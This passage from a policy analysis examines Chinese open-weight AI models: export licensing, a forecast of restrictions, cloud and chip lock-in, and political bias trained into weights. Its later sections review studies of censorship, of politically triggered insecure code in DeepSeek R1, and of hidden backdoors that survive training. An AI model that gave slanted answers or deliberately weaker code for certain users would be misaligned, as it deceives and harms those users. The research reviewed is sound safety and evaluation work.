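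Some Chinese developers have also changed their licence terms. The two US House chairmen who investigated Airbnb and DoorDash reported new licences that require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. These terms, like Meta's clause for very large users of Llama, matter mainly when a company wants the next version of a model.

These licences could make the export rules affect customers that have so far avoided dealing with Chinese developers. If Airbnb wanted a newer model whose licence required an agreement, the developer would be licensing Chinese technology to a foreign company, and would have to register the agreement if the model were on the list. Officials also might not regard a model with such a clause as open source, in which case the developer might need an ordinary licence. Airbnb would then depend on the consent of both the developer and a Chinese ministry,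 whereas it could download earlier models without asking either.

### A forecast of restrictions in 2028

Ten weeks before the October announcement, three researchers at the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, predicted that China would gradually limit the open release of its best models from around late 2028 (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026, *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*). They argued that open release served several Chinese interests, including prestige, cloud revenue and pressure on American prices, so Beijing would need strong reasons to give it up. They named three thresholds that China would have to cross, roughly in order, before restriction made sense.

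First, the Chinese industry would have to shrink from hundreds of developers to between five and eight large ones, because Beijing can coordinate five firms but not seven hundred, according to Kotasthane and colleagues. Companies had registered 820 language models with China's internet regulator by early 2026, but the weaker companies are running out of money. American chip controls may speed up the consolidation by making training more expensive for them.

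Next, foreign users would have to depend on Chinese cloud services enough to pay for hosted access when the free downloads stopped. The forecast puts this another 12 to 18 months away. It accepts that Qwen's 200,000 derivatives do not amount to lock-in, which agrees with the evidence that developers readily switch models.

The last threshold comes when further Chinese releases put little extra pressure on American companies' prices, because developers elsewhere are publishing enough good models to keep prices down. In the forecast, this is the most uncertain of the three thresholds.

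Kotasthane and colleagues do not expect a sudden ban. They describe several milder steps that China might take:

- developers publish weights about six months after offering the model as a service
- models above a certain size or ability need a commercial licence for use outside China
- developers publish a model but withhold parts such as the software that lets it act as an agent
- members of Chinese-led groups get better access and technical help

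The October draft already contains versions of three of these: size and ability tests, separate controls on agent technology, and easier terms for members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. It does not require a delay, though Alibaba chose one for Qwen3.8-Max. According to the forecast, the industry was still consolidating and China had not crossed the other two thresholds.

The forecast expected the legal framework for controls to appear later than it did. It may still be right about when controls will start to hurt foreign users, because automatic licences leave open releases almost untouched for now. Its thresholds describe when restriction would benefit China commercially and diplomatically, but a ministry worried about malicious code, or about another Manus, has reason to prepare controls much earlier. The forecast does cite a *Financial Times* report from July that regulators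 were asking companies whether foreigners should still be able to download weights freely. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) mentions a Reuters report of similar talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, which also covered unreleased models.

### How long rivals would need to catch up

Even if China crossed all three thresholds, withholding its models would give it little bargaining power unless rivals were slow to replace them. The time rivals need to match a withheld release is the substitution delay, which Kotasthane and colleagues call the "compensation delay". If the delay is only a few months, China would lose users and gain almost nothing, but a delay of 12 to 18 months could give it time to bargain, especially with developing countries that have built on its models.

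Under the earlier estimate for an ageing model, Marlow's loss grows with the square of the time rivals need to match a withheld model. If the next Qwen were withheld, Marlow would lose €2,500 if rivals matched it in three months, €40,000 if they took a year and €90,000 if they took eighteen months. Marlow would not concede more than that loss to get the model. It would concede less if it could use the same model through an API, although the supplier could also withdraw that service.

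The third threshold creates a problem for the forecast. China crosses it when developers elsewhere are already publishing plenty of good models, so the substitution delay is likely to be short. China would lose little by restricting exports at that point, but the threat to do so would also be weak. Beijing would have more leverage if it acted while its developers were clearly ahead in open weights, but it would also give up more of the benefits of openness.

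Nobody can measure the delay in advance, but the weak showing of American open-weight models in the House committees' ranking suggests that it could be substantial. However, American companies have closed models that are better than any of these, and one of them could publish the weights of last year's model within days if it wanted to and its government allowed it. The delay may therefore depend more on whether rivals are willing to release their models' weights than on how fast they can train new models.

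Kotasthane and colleagues note that China never restricted exports of solar panels despite dominating the market, because its manufacturers needed foreign sales. They think AI is different because a panel works for years without its maker, while a model needs updates and support. This overstates the difference for open-weight models, since a downloaded copy also keeps working without its developer.

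### An unsettled balance

Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that Beijing has not decided how to balance development and security for open models, though Chinese policy has long required both. Some observers took Xi's July call to "encourage open source and openness" as a firm commitment to open weights, but Webster points out that the phrase goes back to a 2017 plan, before today's language models existed, and that the same speech called for AI to remain secure and controllable.

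The October draft fits well with what Webster wrote in August. The ministries created a way to control weights and, in the same document, promised not to use it against most open releases. Officials who wanted to keep publishing weights and officials who wanted to stop could both support that text.

Webster doubts the popular theory that Beijing will restrict open models once dissidents can use them to escape censorship. Anyone trying to reach a large audience in China would still have to go through platforms that check identities and monitor users, and the best models can need millions of dollars of hardware. A cyber threat to China's own interests seems a more plausible trigger. The government had evidently not found DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 too dangerous to publish, and in British and American tests Kimi K3 was still much worse than the best closed models at exploiting software.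 A Chinese developer that closed this gap and then applied to publish its weights would test the promise of automatic licences much more severely than DeepSeek and MiniMax did.

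## Chinese models supplied with chips and cloud services

A free model still needs processors, and some of the companies that give models away also make processors or rent them out. Marlow, the hypothetical grid contractor, could replace a downloaded model fairly easily, but it would have more trouble leaving a cloud provider or replacing a room full of servers.

Sharma (2026), a law professor at Fordham University, argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that China gains from free models through later charges for the cloud services, chips and support around them. Sharma accepts that a downloaded model gives a country real control over one part of its AI system.

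### From a free download to a cloud bill

Alibaba is the clearest case because it publishes Qwen and runs a large cloud business. A developer tries Qwen for free and builds a product on it. As the product gains users, the developer needs more processors than it owns and rents them from Alibaba Cloud. Alibaba spends the revenue on data centres and the next version of Qwen, which attracts more developers.

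Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, has described the plan openly, saying that open source "will drive demand for AI, it will drive training needs", and that a lot of demand for running models will follow. In early 2026 he said that companies that only develop models struggle to make money from open source, unlike companies such as Alibaba and Google, which also own a cloud. Kotasthane and colleagues, who quote both statements, report that Alibaba's cloud revenue grew 34% in the year to the September 2025 quarter and that its AI-related revenue at least doubled.

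They credit much of this growth to developers who build on free Qwen models. That may be right, but the figures don't separate those developers from customers who came for other reasons, or foreign customers from Chinese ones. Bamboo Works' *Where China's AI models really make money* says that in the Chinese market, AI companies earn mainly from cloud platforms, project contracts and computing use, so much of Alibaba's growth could have come from inside China.

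The weakest step is from downloading the model to using Alibaba's cloud, since a permissive licence lets anyone host the model. Airbnb runs Alibaba's Qwen on the infrastructure of an American provider, which collects the hosting fees, and Bot Mutiny reports that Airbnb had paid no Chinese developer.

Kotasthane and colleagues put the cost of training a frontier open-weight model at about $200 million. If each cloud customer the model attracted brought in $30,000 of profit a year, Alibaba would need about 6,700 such customers to recover that cost in a year. But Alibaba needs a good model for its own services anyway, so publishing the weights can be profitable with far fewer, provided that it gains more customers than it loses to other hosts.

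*Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) used Hugging Face data to estimate the incentives of model owners in general. The short-term benefits of openness covered less than half of its immediate costs, so owners must expect later benefits. These could include cloud revenue, but also reputation or easier hiring.

Chinese developers don't seem to rely on cloud revenue alone. When Alibaba began to move away from full openness in spring 2026, a commentary in the Taipei Times (2026) noted that prestige doesn't pay for training. Moonshot has no cloud business like Alibaba's, and its Kimi K3 licence requires large hosting companies to negotiate a separate agreement. Sharma writes that revenue from Moonshot's own API has reportedly tripled since the model's release.

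A cloud provider is harder to leave when the customer uses its software tools as well as its processors. If Marlow rents only processors from Alibaba, it can copy its model and data to another host and restart there. If it also uses Alibaba's tools to store fault reports, control staff access and record the model's answers, it has to connect its system to equivalent tools elsewhere. None of this work is specific to Qwen, and Marlow would also have to do it to leave Amazon.

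### Moving between Ascend and CUDA

Hardware can make a supplier harder to leave because chips from different makers need different software. Programmers use Nvidia's processors through a platform called CUDA. It includes kernels, which are small programs that each perform one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, quickly on a particular chip. Huawei's Ascend processors can't run CUDA kernels and have their own software, called CANN.

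The weights are the same numbers on either chip, but the code that does arithmetic with them changes. Most developers write that code in PyTorch, a framework that calls a suitable kernel for each operation. If Huawei's software has a kernel for every operation in Marlow's model, Marlow may need to change only a few lines. If a kernel is missing, an engineer has to write it or rearrange the calculation.

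A large model may have to be divided differently across the new chips if they have less memory or slower connections between them. The new chips may also round numbers differently, which occasionally changes a word in an answer, so Marlow would want to repeat its tests even though the model is the same.

Long, Liu and colleagues (2025) complain in *Suggestions on building China's artificial intelligence open source innovation ecosystem* that most Chinese AI frameworks are built on foreign ones such as PyTorch. This helps adopters, because a shared framework makes it easier to leave Huawei. A project written entirely in MindSpore, Huawei's own framework, would need more rewriting to move.

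Popular models could be moved between Chinese and American chips fairly quickly in 2026. When DeepSeek released its latest model in the spring, eight Chinese chipmakers had it running on their processors the same day. Sharma says that moving a Chinese model to American chips takes "days, not years". These examples make the process look somewhat easier than it is, since the chipmakers had every reason to prepare for a famous model. Marlow would benefit from the chipmakers' work if it ran a standard version, but would have to move any unusual code of its own.

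Sharma sees a longer-term attempt to make hardware follow the models. In August 2025 DeepSeek released a model in a number format that it said was designed for the next generation of Chinese chips. The format groups small numbers under a shared scale, which must be a power of two. For example, a stored 3 with a scale of 1/16 means 3/16. Any other chip can do that multiplication and store the result in a format it supports, so the format doesn't lock users into Chinese chips, although the conversion may use more memory and lose some speed.

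Few users yet choose Chinese chips for their performance. Kotasthane and colleagues estimate that Huawei's Ascend has about 60% of the performance of Nvidia's H100 for running models, so a job that needs ten H100s would need about 17 Ascend processors. MERICS, a German research institute on China, also found that Chinese AI chips did not match Nvidia's. A foreign buyer may still choose Huawei for a lower price or a loan, or because American export rules prevent the buyer from getting Nvidia's chips.

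Once a buyer has paid for the machines, they probably lock it in more than the software does. Suppose Marlow bought Ascend servers for €200,000 and could resell them for €50,000. Replacing them at the same price would add €150,000 to the €160,000 it would spend on changing its model. Marlow could avoid the extra cost by running a different model on the old servers, unless a government had banned the servers themselves.

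Small devices are also awkward because someone has to visit each site to remove them. The Polish research centre OSW (2025) expects cheap boards such as the OrangePi AIpro to help spread Chinese models through the economy. If Marlow put one in each of 400 substations, removing them all at two hours a visit would take 800 hours. Marlow could send a new model to all of them over the network in an evening.

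### Malaysia, Egypt and Ethiopia

China already has a channel for selling such packages abroad. DFRLab's *AI cooperation under the shadow of China’s Digital Silk Road* (2026) describes the Digital Silk Road, the digital part of the Belt and Road infrastructure programme, as a central route for China's work with developing countries on networks and, increasingly, AI. Zhipu now offers "sovereign AI agents" to Belt and Road governments.

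Malaysia's project is the best-known attempt to combine a Chinese model with Chinese chips. In 2025 the government announced a sovereign AI system that would run DeepSeek on Huawei processors, then retracted the announcement within a day under American pressure. Sharma gives no contract value or number of chips, and the withdrawn announcement is not evidence that Huawei delivered any. The episode is stronger evidence of American leverage over Malaysia than of Chinese leverage.

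Huawei opened a cloud region (a group of data centres that serves local customers) in Egypt and launched an Arabic language model with it. A ministry that used both would depend on one company for its model, cloud and probably its processors. But this is a poor example of a free model drawing customers into a paid cloud, because Huawei launched the two together and Sharma doesn't describe the model as open-weight. The launch also doesn't show how many Egyptian organisations use either.

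Ethiopia's telephone network is an older case that doesn't involve AI, but its results are known. In 2006 the Chinese equipment maker ZTE offered $1.5 billion of state credit to build a national network. Ethiopia got the growth it wanted, with mobile subscriptions increasing more than tenfold in five years. But it also awarded very large contracts without competition and took on more than a decade of repayments. It split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei to regain some bargaining power.

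Ethiopia's dependence came from debt and installed equipment, neither of which comes with a downloaded model. An AI package that includes a loan and a data centre could create similar dependence even if the model were free. The second supplier helped Ethiopia negotiate, but it was also Chinese, so it did little to reduce dependence on China.

Other projects combine Chinese and American suppliers. Alibaba helped train Singapore's SEA-LION, but version 4.5 runs on a single Nvidia processor. Sharma also says that African sovereign-AI projects rely heavily on American clouds and grants. So far, there is little evidence that adopting Chinese models leads countries to buy Chinese infrastructure.

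Training courses may have a slower effect. Sharma reports that Huawei has promised to train 300,000 people in Pakistan and 150,000 in sub-Saharan Africa. Engineers who learned on Huawei's tools may prefer them in their next job, much as typists who knew QWERTY kept choosing it. American companies run similar programmes for the same reason.

### The 29-country organisation

The World AI Cooperation Organization gives this work a diplomatic setting. Xi Jinping announced the organization in July, on his first visit to the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, and pledged 5,000 AI training places for developing countries. Huawei has promised about 90 times as many in Africa and Pakistan.

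Lim and Wen (2026) report in *Can China win over the world with open-weight AI models?* that many analysts see the organisation as a rival to Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on supply chains for chips, AI and minerals. Xi offered AI as an "international public good" and warned of "new historical injustices" if access were unequal. The state-affiliated account Yuyuan Tantian wrote of exploring "another order".

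Members may find it easier to get Chinese technology, since China promises them more support in its draft export controls. Neither that promise nor the training places oblige members to buy Huawei servers. The organisation could become a way to sell complete systems, but it was less than five months old in early December, and its members are not necessarily customers.

### Evidence that China wants dependence

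The two US House chairmen who investigated Airbnb and DoorDash say Beijing is seeking "long-term dependence". In the foreword to their report, published by the House Committee on Homeland Security, they cite a State Council direction to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". They also cite researchers at a state academy who described combining "low-cost technology exports" with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding".

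The first phrase is weak evidence of an intent to lock users in. Its usual Chinese equivalent is 国际影响力, which Long and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences use to mean reach and recognition. They complain that China's open-source platforms have too little of it to attract talent from around the world. A government that wants its software widely known and used might also want users to be unable to leave, but the phrase doesn't show that.

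"High-stickiness ecosystem binding" sounds much more deliberate, but the foreword doesn't name the researchers or their paper, or quote the original Chinese. "Stickiness" is also an ordinary term in Chinese business for keeping customers. The chairmen then added the words "to create lasting dependence" themselves. The researchers' phrase does not appear in the paper by Long and colleagues, which Kotasthane and colleagues treat as close to an official statement of why China values open models. Without the original sentence, it is hard to tell whether the researchers were recommending a policy or describing DeepSeek's success.

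*Thoughts on AI innovation and open source development* (Wu, 2025), another article from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, sums up DeepSeek's approach as 以软补硬 (using software to make up for hardware), 开源传播 (spreading through open source) and 生态优先 (putting the ecosystem first). Kotasthane and colleagues quote the second phrase as "acquiring users through open source", a translation that sounds more commercial.

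There is better evidence that Chinese writers want lasting influence. In *China's AI Gambit*, a translated essay from June 2025, Liu proposes exporting products with Chinese open-source standards built in, so that adopting the product means adopting the standard. Liu, who directs a robotics centre in Shenzhen, also wants a Chinese equivalent of Hugging Face and more Chinese engineers working in Belt and Road countries. The proposal follows the example of the American spread of TCP/IP, the rules by which computers exchange data on the internet.

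The comparison supports a milder worry than the chairmen's. TCP/IP gave American engineers great influence over how the internet developed, but nobody has to buy an American router to use it. Liu's essay is also one scholar's proposal to the state, and in it Liu acknowledges that China's open-source community and influence over standards still trail America's.

A briefing on the commerce ministry's website, *开源大模型DeepSeek实现三个“首次”* (2025), comes closest to the cloud argument. It predicts that cheaper deployment will lead to large-scale use of related hardware, software and services, and urges China to take advantage of the open-source trend. This is evidence of an interest in selling the surrounding products, but not of a plan to keep foreign customers from leaving them.

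Zhang and Chen (2026), of Fudan University in China, recommend combining open source with local deployment to help developing countries build their own capacity. A country that did this would depend less on Alibaba's cloud and could leave it more easily.

### Commercial and domestic reasons

China began supporting open source largely to protect itself from dependence on American technology. MERICS (2021) describes how students at blacklisted Chinese universities lost access to MATLAB, an American programming tool, in June 2020. Two months later, the industry ministry chose Gitee as China's alternative to GitHub. Long and colleagues also worry about reliance on American code platforms, noting that GitHub once restricted developers in Iran and Syria. They add that open models lack a sustainable way to make a profit, which suggests that the path from free model to cloud revenue is not working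 well.

The Chinese state seems to have begun directing open source late. Kevin Xu, who once led GitHub's international expansion, writes in *Chinese Open Source* that open source in China was mostly an organic subculture until DeepSeek made it famous, and that the country's leadership had never treated it as strategic, as it had batteries or solar power. MERICS also found that models receive less direct state support than chips.

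The founders give mixed reasons for publishing their models. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one". Moonshot's Yang Zhilin said in March 2024 that it would probably be irrational for a company with a leading model to publish it, but that companies that were behind might publish theirs. After Moonshot published its own models, Yang described openness as partly a belief and partly a market strategy, since it helps a developer find customers.

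Kotasthane and colleagues reject another theory, that Chinese companies publish weights because American chip controls leave them too few processors to serve customers themselves. They point out that Alibaba has the most computing power of any Chinese developer and publishes the most models, and that Chinese clouds have spare capacity. Luong cites data-centre use of only 20% to 30% in regions that offered cheap electricity. A company with idle processors has a good commercial reason to give away models that need processors to run, whatever the government wants.

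The evidence shows that the Chinese state wants its models used widely abroad and expects its industry to profit. It is much less certain whether the state also wants to lock foreign users in. The motive matters less to Marlow than the contract, because an Ascend server is just as expensive to replace even if the seller only wanted a sale.

### The two loops

Luong's *Two Loops*, written for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, argues that China can gain from open models through two feedback loops, without relying on cloud revenue. In the first, developers download a model, adapt it and publish their versions. Laboratories learn from these versions and release better models, which more people adopt. In the second, factories and robots use the models and generate data that improves the next version.

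Small models connect the loops because a factory can fine-tune one to inspect products, run it on cheap processors and train it again on the new images. Luong cites a factory in Guangdong where camera data helped AI improve quality checks, which cut equipment repair rates by 20% and saved more than 1 million yuan a year. American chip controls would do little to slow this process because they mainly target the training of large models.

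A foreign adopter contributes less to this process than the argument may imply. Alibaba learns nothing from Marlow's adapter and fault reports if Marlow keeps them private. If Marlow publishes the adapter, both Alibaba and Google can study it. The industrial data comes mainly from factories in China, and even there it is hard to pool. Luong quotes Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie, who called China's high-quality data "fragmented and scattered".

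The loops could still increase dependence by making Chinese industrial models better than any others. Marlow might then want each new release because no rival had trained a model on data from as many transformers or circuit breakers. This dependence would last only as long as the Chinese models stayed better. Luong shows how such an advantage could grow but doesn't measure it, and one factory's savings are weak evidence of a national advantage.

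Luong also does not settle whether China's strategy reflects preference or necessity, calling this "an open question" in the introduction. However, Kotasthane and colleagues cite the paper as concluding that the strategy is "a coherent doctrine", not a second-best response to chip controls.

### Nvidia's version of the same strategy

American companies also give models away to sell the products used with them. Nvidia designed Nemotron 3, released in March 2026, to run on its own hardware. An agency that adopts Nemotron for free may then buy Nvidia's processors, as customers of the Palantir system do. Nvidia also makes "sovereign AI" deals with governments, and Sharma admits that these deals build dependence on Nvidia.

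Sharma thinks the Chinese version is more worrying because the money supports state-backed chips and data centres as part of a national strategy. State backing affects who might use the dependence and for what purpose, but it doesn't make a Huawei server harder to replace than an Nvidia one. Nvidia also has an advantage because far more engineers already know CUDA. Malaysia's retraction shows that a government can influence another country's choice of AI supplier without owning the company that makes the chips.

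Buyers can check some of this before they sign. Marlow could ask a supplier to run the finished system on another company's processors for a week, using Marlow's own fault reports, and to list everything that had to change. If the supplier can't do it, Marlow would at least learn how hard it would be to leave while it could still choose another supplier.

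## What a developer's choices leave behind in the weights

Marlow, the hypothetical grid contractor, could learn how hard it is to leave a supplier by running a week's trial on another company's processors, but it would learn little about the behaviour that training put into the model. Alibaba cannot control a copy of Qwen that Marlow has downloaded, but its training choices may still influence the copy's answers.

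Chinese developers have a legal reason to train models to avoid certain subjects. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and many providers must pass a security assessment before offering a service to the public. A developer can comply by filtering content on its servers or by training the model to avoid certain subjects, but only the trained behaviour remains when someone downloads the model. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports testing DeepSeek's R1 on 646 sensitive topics through DeepSeek's API, which sometimes returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. The message probably came from a filter on DeepSeek's servers, so a hospital running its own copy of R1 would not see it.

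### Answers about Chinese politics

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu) tested nine models on 145 questions about Chinese politics, asking each question in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time, three other Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, and the American models refused at most 2.8% of the time. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology.

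American government tests support this. In September 2025, CAISI, the AI testing centre at the US standards agency NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones and found that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. iHLS's *Study Flags Security Gaps and CCP Alignment in Chinese DeepSeek AI Models* reports that the test had 190 questions in English and Chinese. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives a rate of 5% in English and 12% in Chinese for DeepSeek V3.1, so most of its answers did not repeat the narratives, even though the questions were chosen to elicit them.

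CAISI then tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking with a larger set of questions and found that the model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026, it reported on capability and cost but not politics.

In the most informative experiment on recent models, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the researchers wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the names of the cities and the government. In English, four Chinese models, including Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6, refused 86.1% of the requests about China and 24.0% of the same requests about a foreign country. General caution can't explain that difference, because the requests were otherwise identical. Four American models refused 22.9% and none, respectively.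 Kimi, for example, supplied a plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city but directed the user to official channels when the cities were Chinese.

The gap was much smaller in Chinese, partly because the models more often gave an evasive answer instead of refusing outright. In Chinese, 23% of political answers were evasive, compared with 2% in English. A test that counts only refusals would miss evasive answers.

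Liu and colleagues could not separate trained behaviour from server filters. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, avoided this problem by running R1's weights locally. They collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored but that three American models did not treat as harmful. R1 refused only 2.7% of them outright. On the rest, it skipped its usual reasoning and produced a stock answer favourable to China, such as a statement that Taiwan has always been Chinese territory. Because the researchers kept only prompts that triggered censorship, these results don't measure how often it occurs in ordinary use.

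### Law, training data and benchmarks

None of these studies has direct evidence of a developer's training decisions. Chinese models might answer differently only because they learned from Chinese text that was already heavily censored. Pan and Xu tested this explanation by comparing the models' answers across languages. Every model refused more often in Chinese, as the explanation predicts, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. The two groups' results were also closer on 30 less sensitive questions, so a general lack of ability is unlikely to explain the gap.

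An early version of Zhipu's ChatGLM, released before the 2023 rules took effect, had the lowest refusal rate of the four Chinese models. That fits the view that regulation matters, but ChatGLM also came out of a university, and one model is weak evidence. Pan and Xu say they have not proved a causal link.

Benchmarks may add to the effect. China Media Project's *How AI Is Tested for Loyalty* (2025) describes two Chinese benchmarks, C-Eval and CMMLU, that include questions on how to discuss China's political system. DeepSeek and Alibaba both advertise high scores on them. A developer that wanted a good score would have a reason to teach its model the official answers even if no regulator had asked it to.

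Training data clearly has some influence on models, including American ones. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. OpenAI and Anthropic presumably did not intend this, but their models learned from Chinese state media, which is plentiful online.

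### Less secure code

A weakness in a program is harder to spot than a stock political answer and may go unnoticed for years. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested whether politically sensitive words made R1 write worse code. The security company ran R1 from its weights, without any server filter, on 50 programming tasks. It combined each task with 121 unrelated descriptions of the customer, such as "for a financial institution based in Tibet", and ran every combination five times, for 30,250 requests.

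When the prompt didn't describe the customer, 19% of the programs DeepSeek-R1 wrote had security vulnerabilities. The share rose to 27.2% when the customer was an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike's headline figure of "up to 50%" is this relative increase of 43%, rounded up. R1 also refused 45% of requests for code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, sometimes after planning the whole program in its reasoning.

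The Tibet figure is less solid than it looks. The model wrote 250 programs for each description, so 27.2% means 68 vulnerable programs, compared with about 47 when there was no description. If the results were independent, chance alone would produce an increase that large in one or two of the other 120 settings. But CrowdStrike also reports statistically significant effects for several triggers, including mentions of Uyghurs and Falun Gong, which a chance result in one setting would not explain. An AI judge scored the code and agreed with a human on 91% of a sample of 85 answers.

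CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests emergent misalignment as a cause, in which training on one narrow kind of behaviour has harmful effects elsewhere. Training R1 to treat Falun Gong as objectionable might have linked the name to bad behaviour in general, including bad programming. Alternatively, training R1 to refuse requests that mention Falun Gong might lower the quality of its work when it complies. CrowdStrike had no access to DeepSeek's training, so both explanations are guesses.

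The experiment tested the January 2025 release of R1 and a smaller version of it, not Qwen or DeepSeek's later models. A Taiwanese utility has more reason than Marlow to repeat it on a current model, since an accurate description of the utility's work could contain a trigger. The utility could request the same programs with and without its name and location in the prompt, and leave both out if they affected the results.

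### Why fine-tuning may leave this behaviour alone

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights only in ways that improve its predictions on the training examples. Marlow's examples are all fault reports, so nothing in them trains the model to answer differently about Taiwan.

The earlier toy adapter responds only to the first activation, which stands for an urgent fault. If a question about Taiwan affects only the second, the adapter adds nothing and Marlow's copy answers as Alibaba's original would. Real models represent different subjects with overlapping sets of numbers, so training on one subject can affect another, as in CrowdStrike's explanation of the insecure code. An adopter can't rely on such side effects to remove a particular behaviour.

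Derived models on sale today can retain political positions from the models they were built on. In *Guided Intelligence*, Colville, Yang and colleagues tested models from ten companies, some Chinese and some building on Chinese models, and found official Chinese positions in all of them. The Japanese company Abeja built a model on Qwen2.5 for use in factories and offices. When asked in Japanese about human rights in Xinjiang, it answered that it was developed by Alibaba Cloud and was inclined to support the Chinese government's position. NurAI, a Malaysian model for Muslim users, is based on DeepSeek V3. It gave a balanced answer to an English question about Taiwan's history "as its own country", but gave the official Chinese position when the phrase was misspelled as "it's own country".

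Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency paid for this qualitative work, in which researchers asked each question only a few times. It shows that the behaviour can survive in derived models but not how often it does.

Distillation can carry the behaviour to a model from another country, such as the Llama-based version of R1 that some Chinese hospitals run. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, searched systematically for subjects that models refuse and found that this version refused to criticise the Chinese Communist Party, while Llama did not. CrowdStrike found the same coding problem in the Llama-based version, often more extreme. An inventory that listed this version as a Llama derivative would not show where the behaviour came from.

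### Attempts to remove it

Perplexity, an American AI search company, retrained R1 to answer the questions it had avoided and published the result as R1 1776. Naseh and colleagues found no censorship in the new model's responses to their prompts, but they judged only about 40% of its answers accurate.

Compression then undid some of Perplexity's retraining. Rager and colleagues found ten groups of topics that the 70-billion-weight version of R1 1776 answered at full precision but refused when they compressed it to 8 bits per weight. The problem affected Perplexity's own service until the company fixed it in April 2025. Rounding may explain the refusals. For example, if retraining moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.53 and compression rounds to the nearest tenth, the weight returns to 0.50.

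A lighter method adjusts a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. *Refusal Steering* (2025) used it on Qwen3-Next-80B, which had refused to describe what young Chinese people think of their political system. The adjusted model gave an answer that was balanced rather than anti-Chinese. Evidently the model already contained the information, and the adjustment only had to remove the refusal.

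*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes R1's censorship as "neither a thin detachable mask on a neutral core nor an immutable essence". That seems right, since a competent team can remove most refusals, but subtler habits, such as which criticisms an answer leaves out, are harder to find and so harder to train away. Most adopters will never look for these habits, and some, like Cursor's customers, do not know which base model they are using.

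Behaviour that a developer hid on purpose would be even harder to deal with. Research shows that it can survive later training, and testing can hardly rule it out because testers do not know which input to try. Apparently, no one has publicly reported a deliberately planted backdoor in a widely used open-weight model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found unusual behaviour in public Qwen and DeepSeek models, but it was their already known sensitivity to Chinese politics.

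### Defaults in American and European models

Every developer makes choices about what its model will refuse to discuss. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) asked 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models about political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. All of them sometimes refused to answer, and the pattern often suited the provider's home audience. DeepSeek and Qwen refused questions about Chinese figures more often than questions about others, and two Russian models refused very often in Russian. But Claude and GPT refused most often in Chinese, and the French company Mistral's model refused most often in Arabic. Domestic politics does not readily explain these results. Some refusals also occurred only because a model did not recognise the person.

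On other questions, a developer's nationality predicts little about its model's answers. In *Hawkish AI?*, Reynolds, Jensen and Atalan asked models how a state should respond to more than 400 international crises. DeepSeek favoured aggressive responses about as much as Google's Gemini, Meta's small Llama and Alibaba's Qwen2 did, and more than GPT-4o did.

American models may have political biases that nobody has measured as thoroughly as those of Chinese models. CAISI's test covers Chinese party narratives, so it could not detect American ones. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) compares CrowdStrike's findings with the behaviour of Grok, the model from Elon Musk's AI company.

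Chinese law requires developers to restrict political content, while American developers mostly choose their own defaults. A user who dislikes one American company's choices can therefore try another's, but all Chinese developers are subject to the same rules. They have applied those rules very differently, however. Alibaba's QwQ-32B refused only 13 of the prompts that Naseh and colleagues had collected from R1. The difference is large, although the comparison exaggerates it because they chose prompts on which R1 had failed and stock answers don't count as refusals.

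### Influence without leverage

CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) warns that the spread of Chinese models gives the Communist Party leverage and embeds its ideology in foreign systems "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". This fairly describes influence over a model's outputs, which requires no threat or contract. A student who asks a Qwen-based chatbot about Xinjiang may get the Chinese government's account without anyone in China knowing about the conversation.

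A supplier has leverage only if it can threaten to withhold something, and it can't do that with behaviour already trained into a downloaded model. Beijing can't make Marlow's copy more biased as a punishment, or less biased in return for a concession. It also can't update the copy, so if China changed its position on a border dispute next year, every model already downloaded would keep giving the old one.

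A developer can change the behavior of an open-weight model already in use only by releasing a new version, which users must choose to install. Colville and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 would discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre in several languages, while a Qwen3 model refused some sensitive questions that Qwen2.5 had answered. Adopters that stayed on Qwen2.5 kept its less restricted answers. Customers of a hosted model can't choose to stay on an older version, and the provider can also cut off their access, so it can have both influence and leverage.

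The influence also depends heavily on what people use a model for. Suppose a public chatbot answers a million questions a day, and one in a thousand concerns Chinese politics. If 5% of those answers repeat a misleading narrative, the rate TechRepublic gives for DeepSeek V3.1 in English, the chatbot gives 50 misleading answers a day. A school or news service might reasonably find this unacceptable, and with well over 100,000 models derived from Qwen, the total across all services could be large. Marlow's model, however, sorts fault reports and may never receive such a question.

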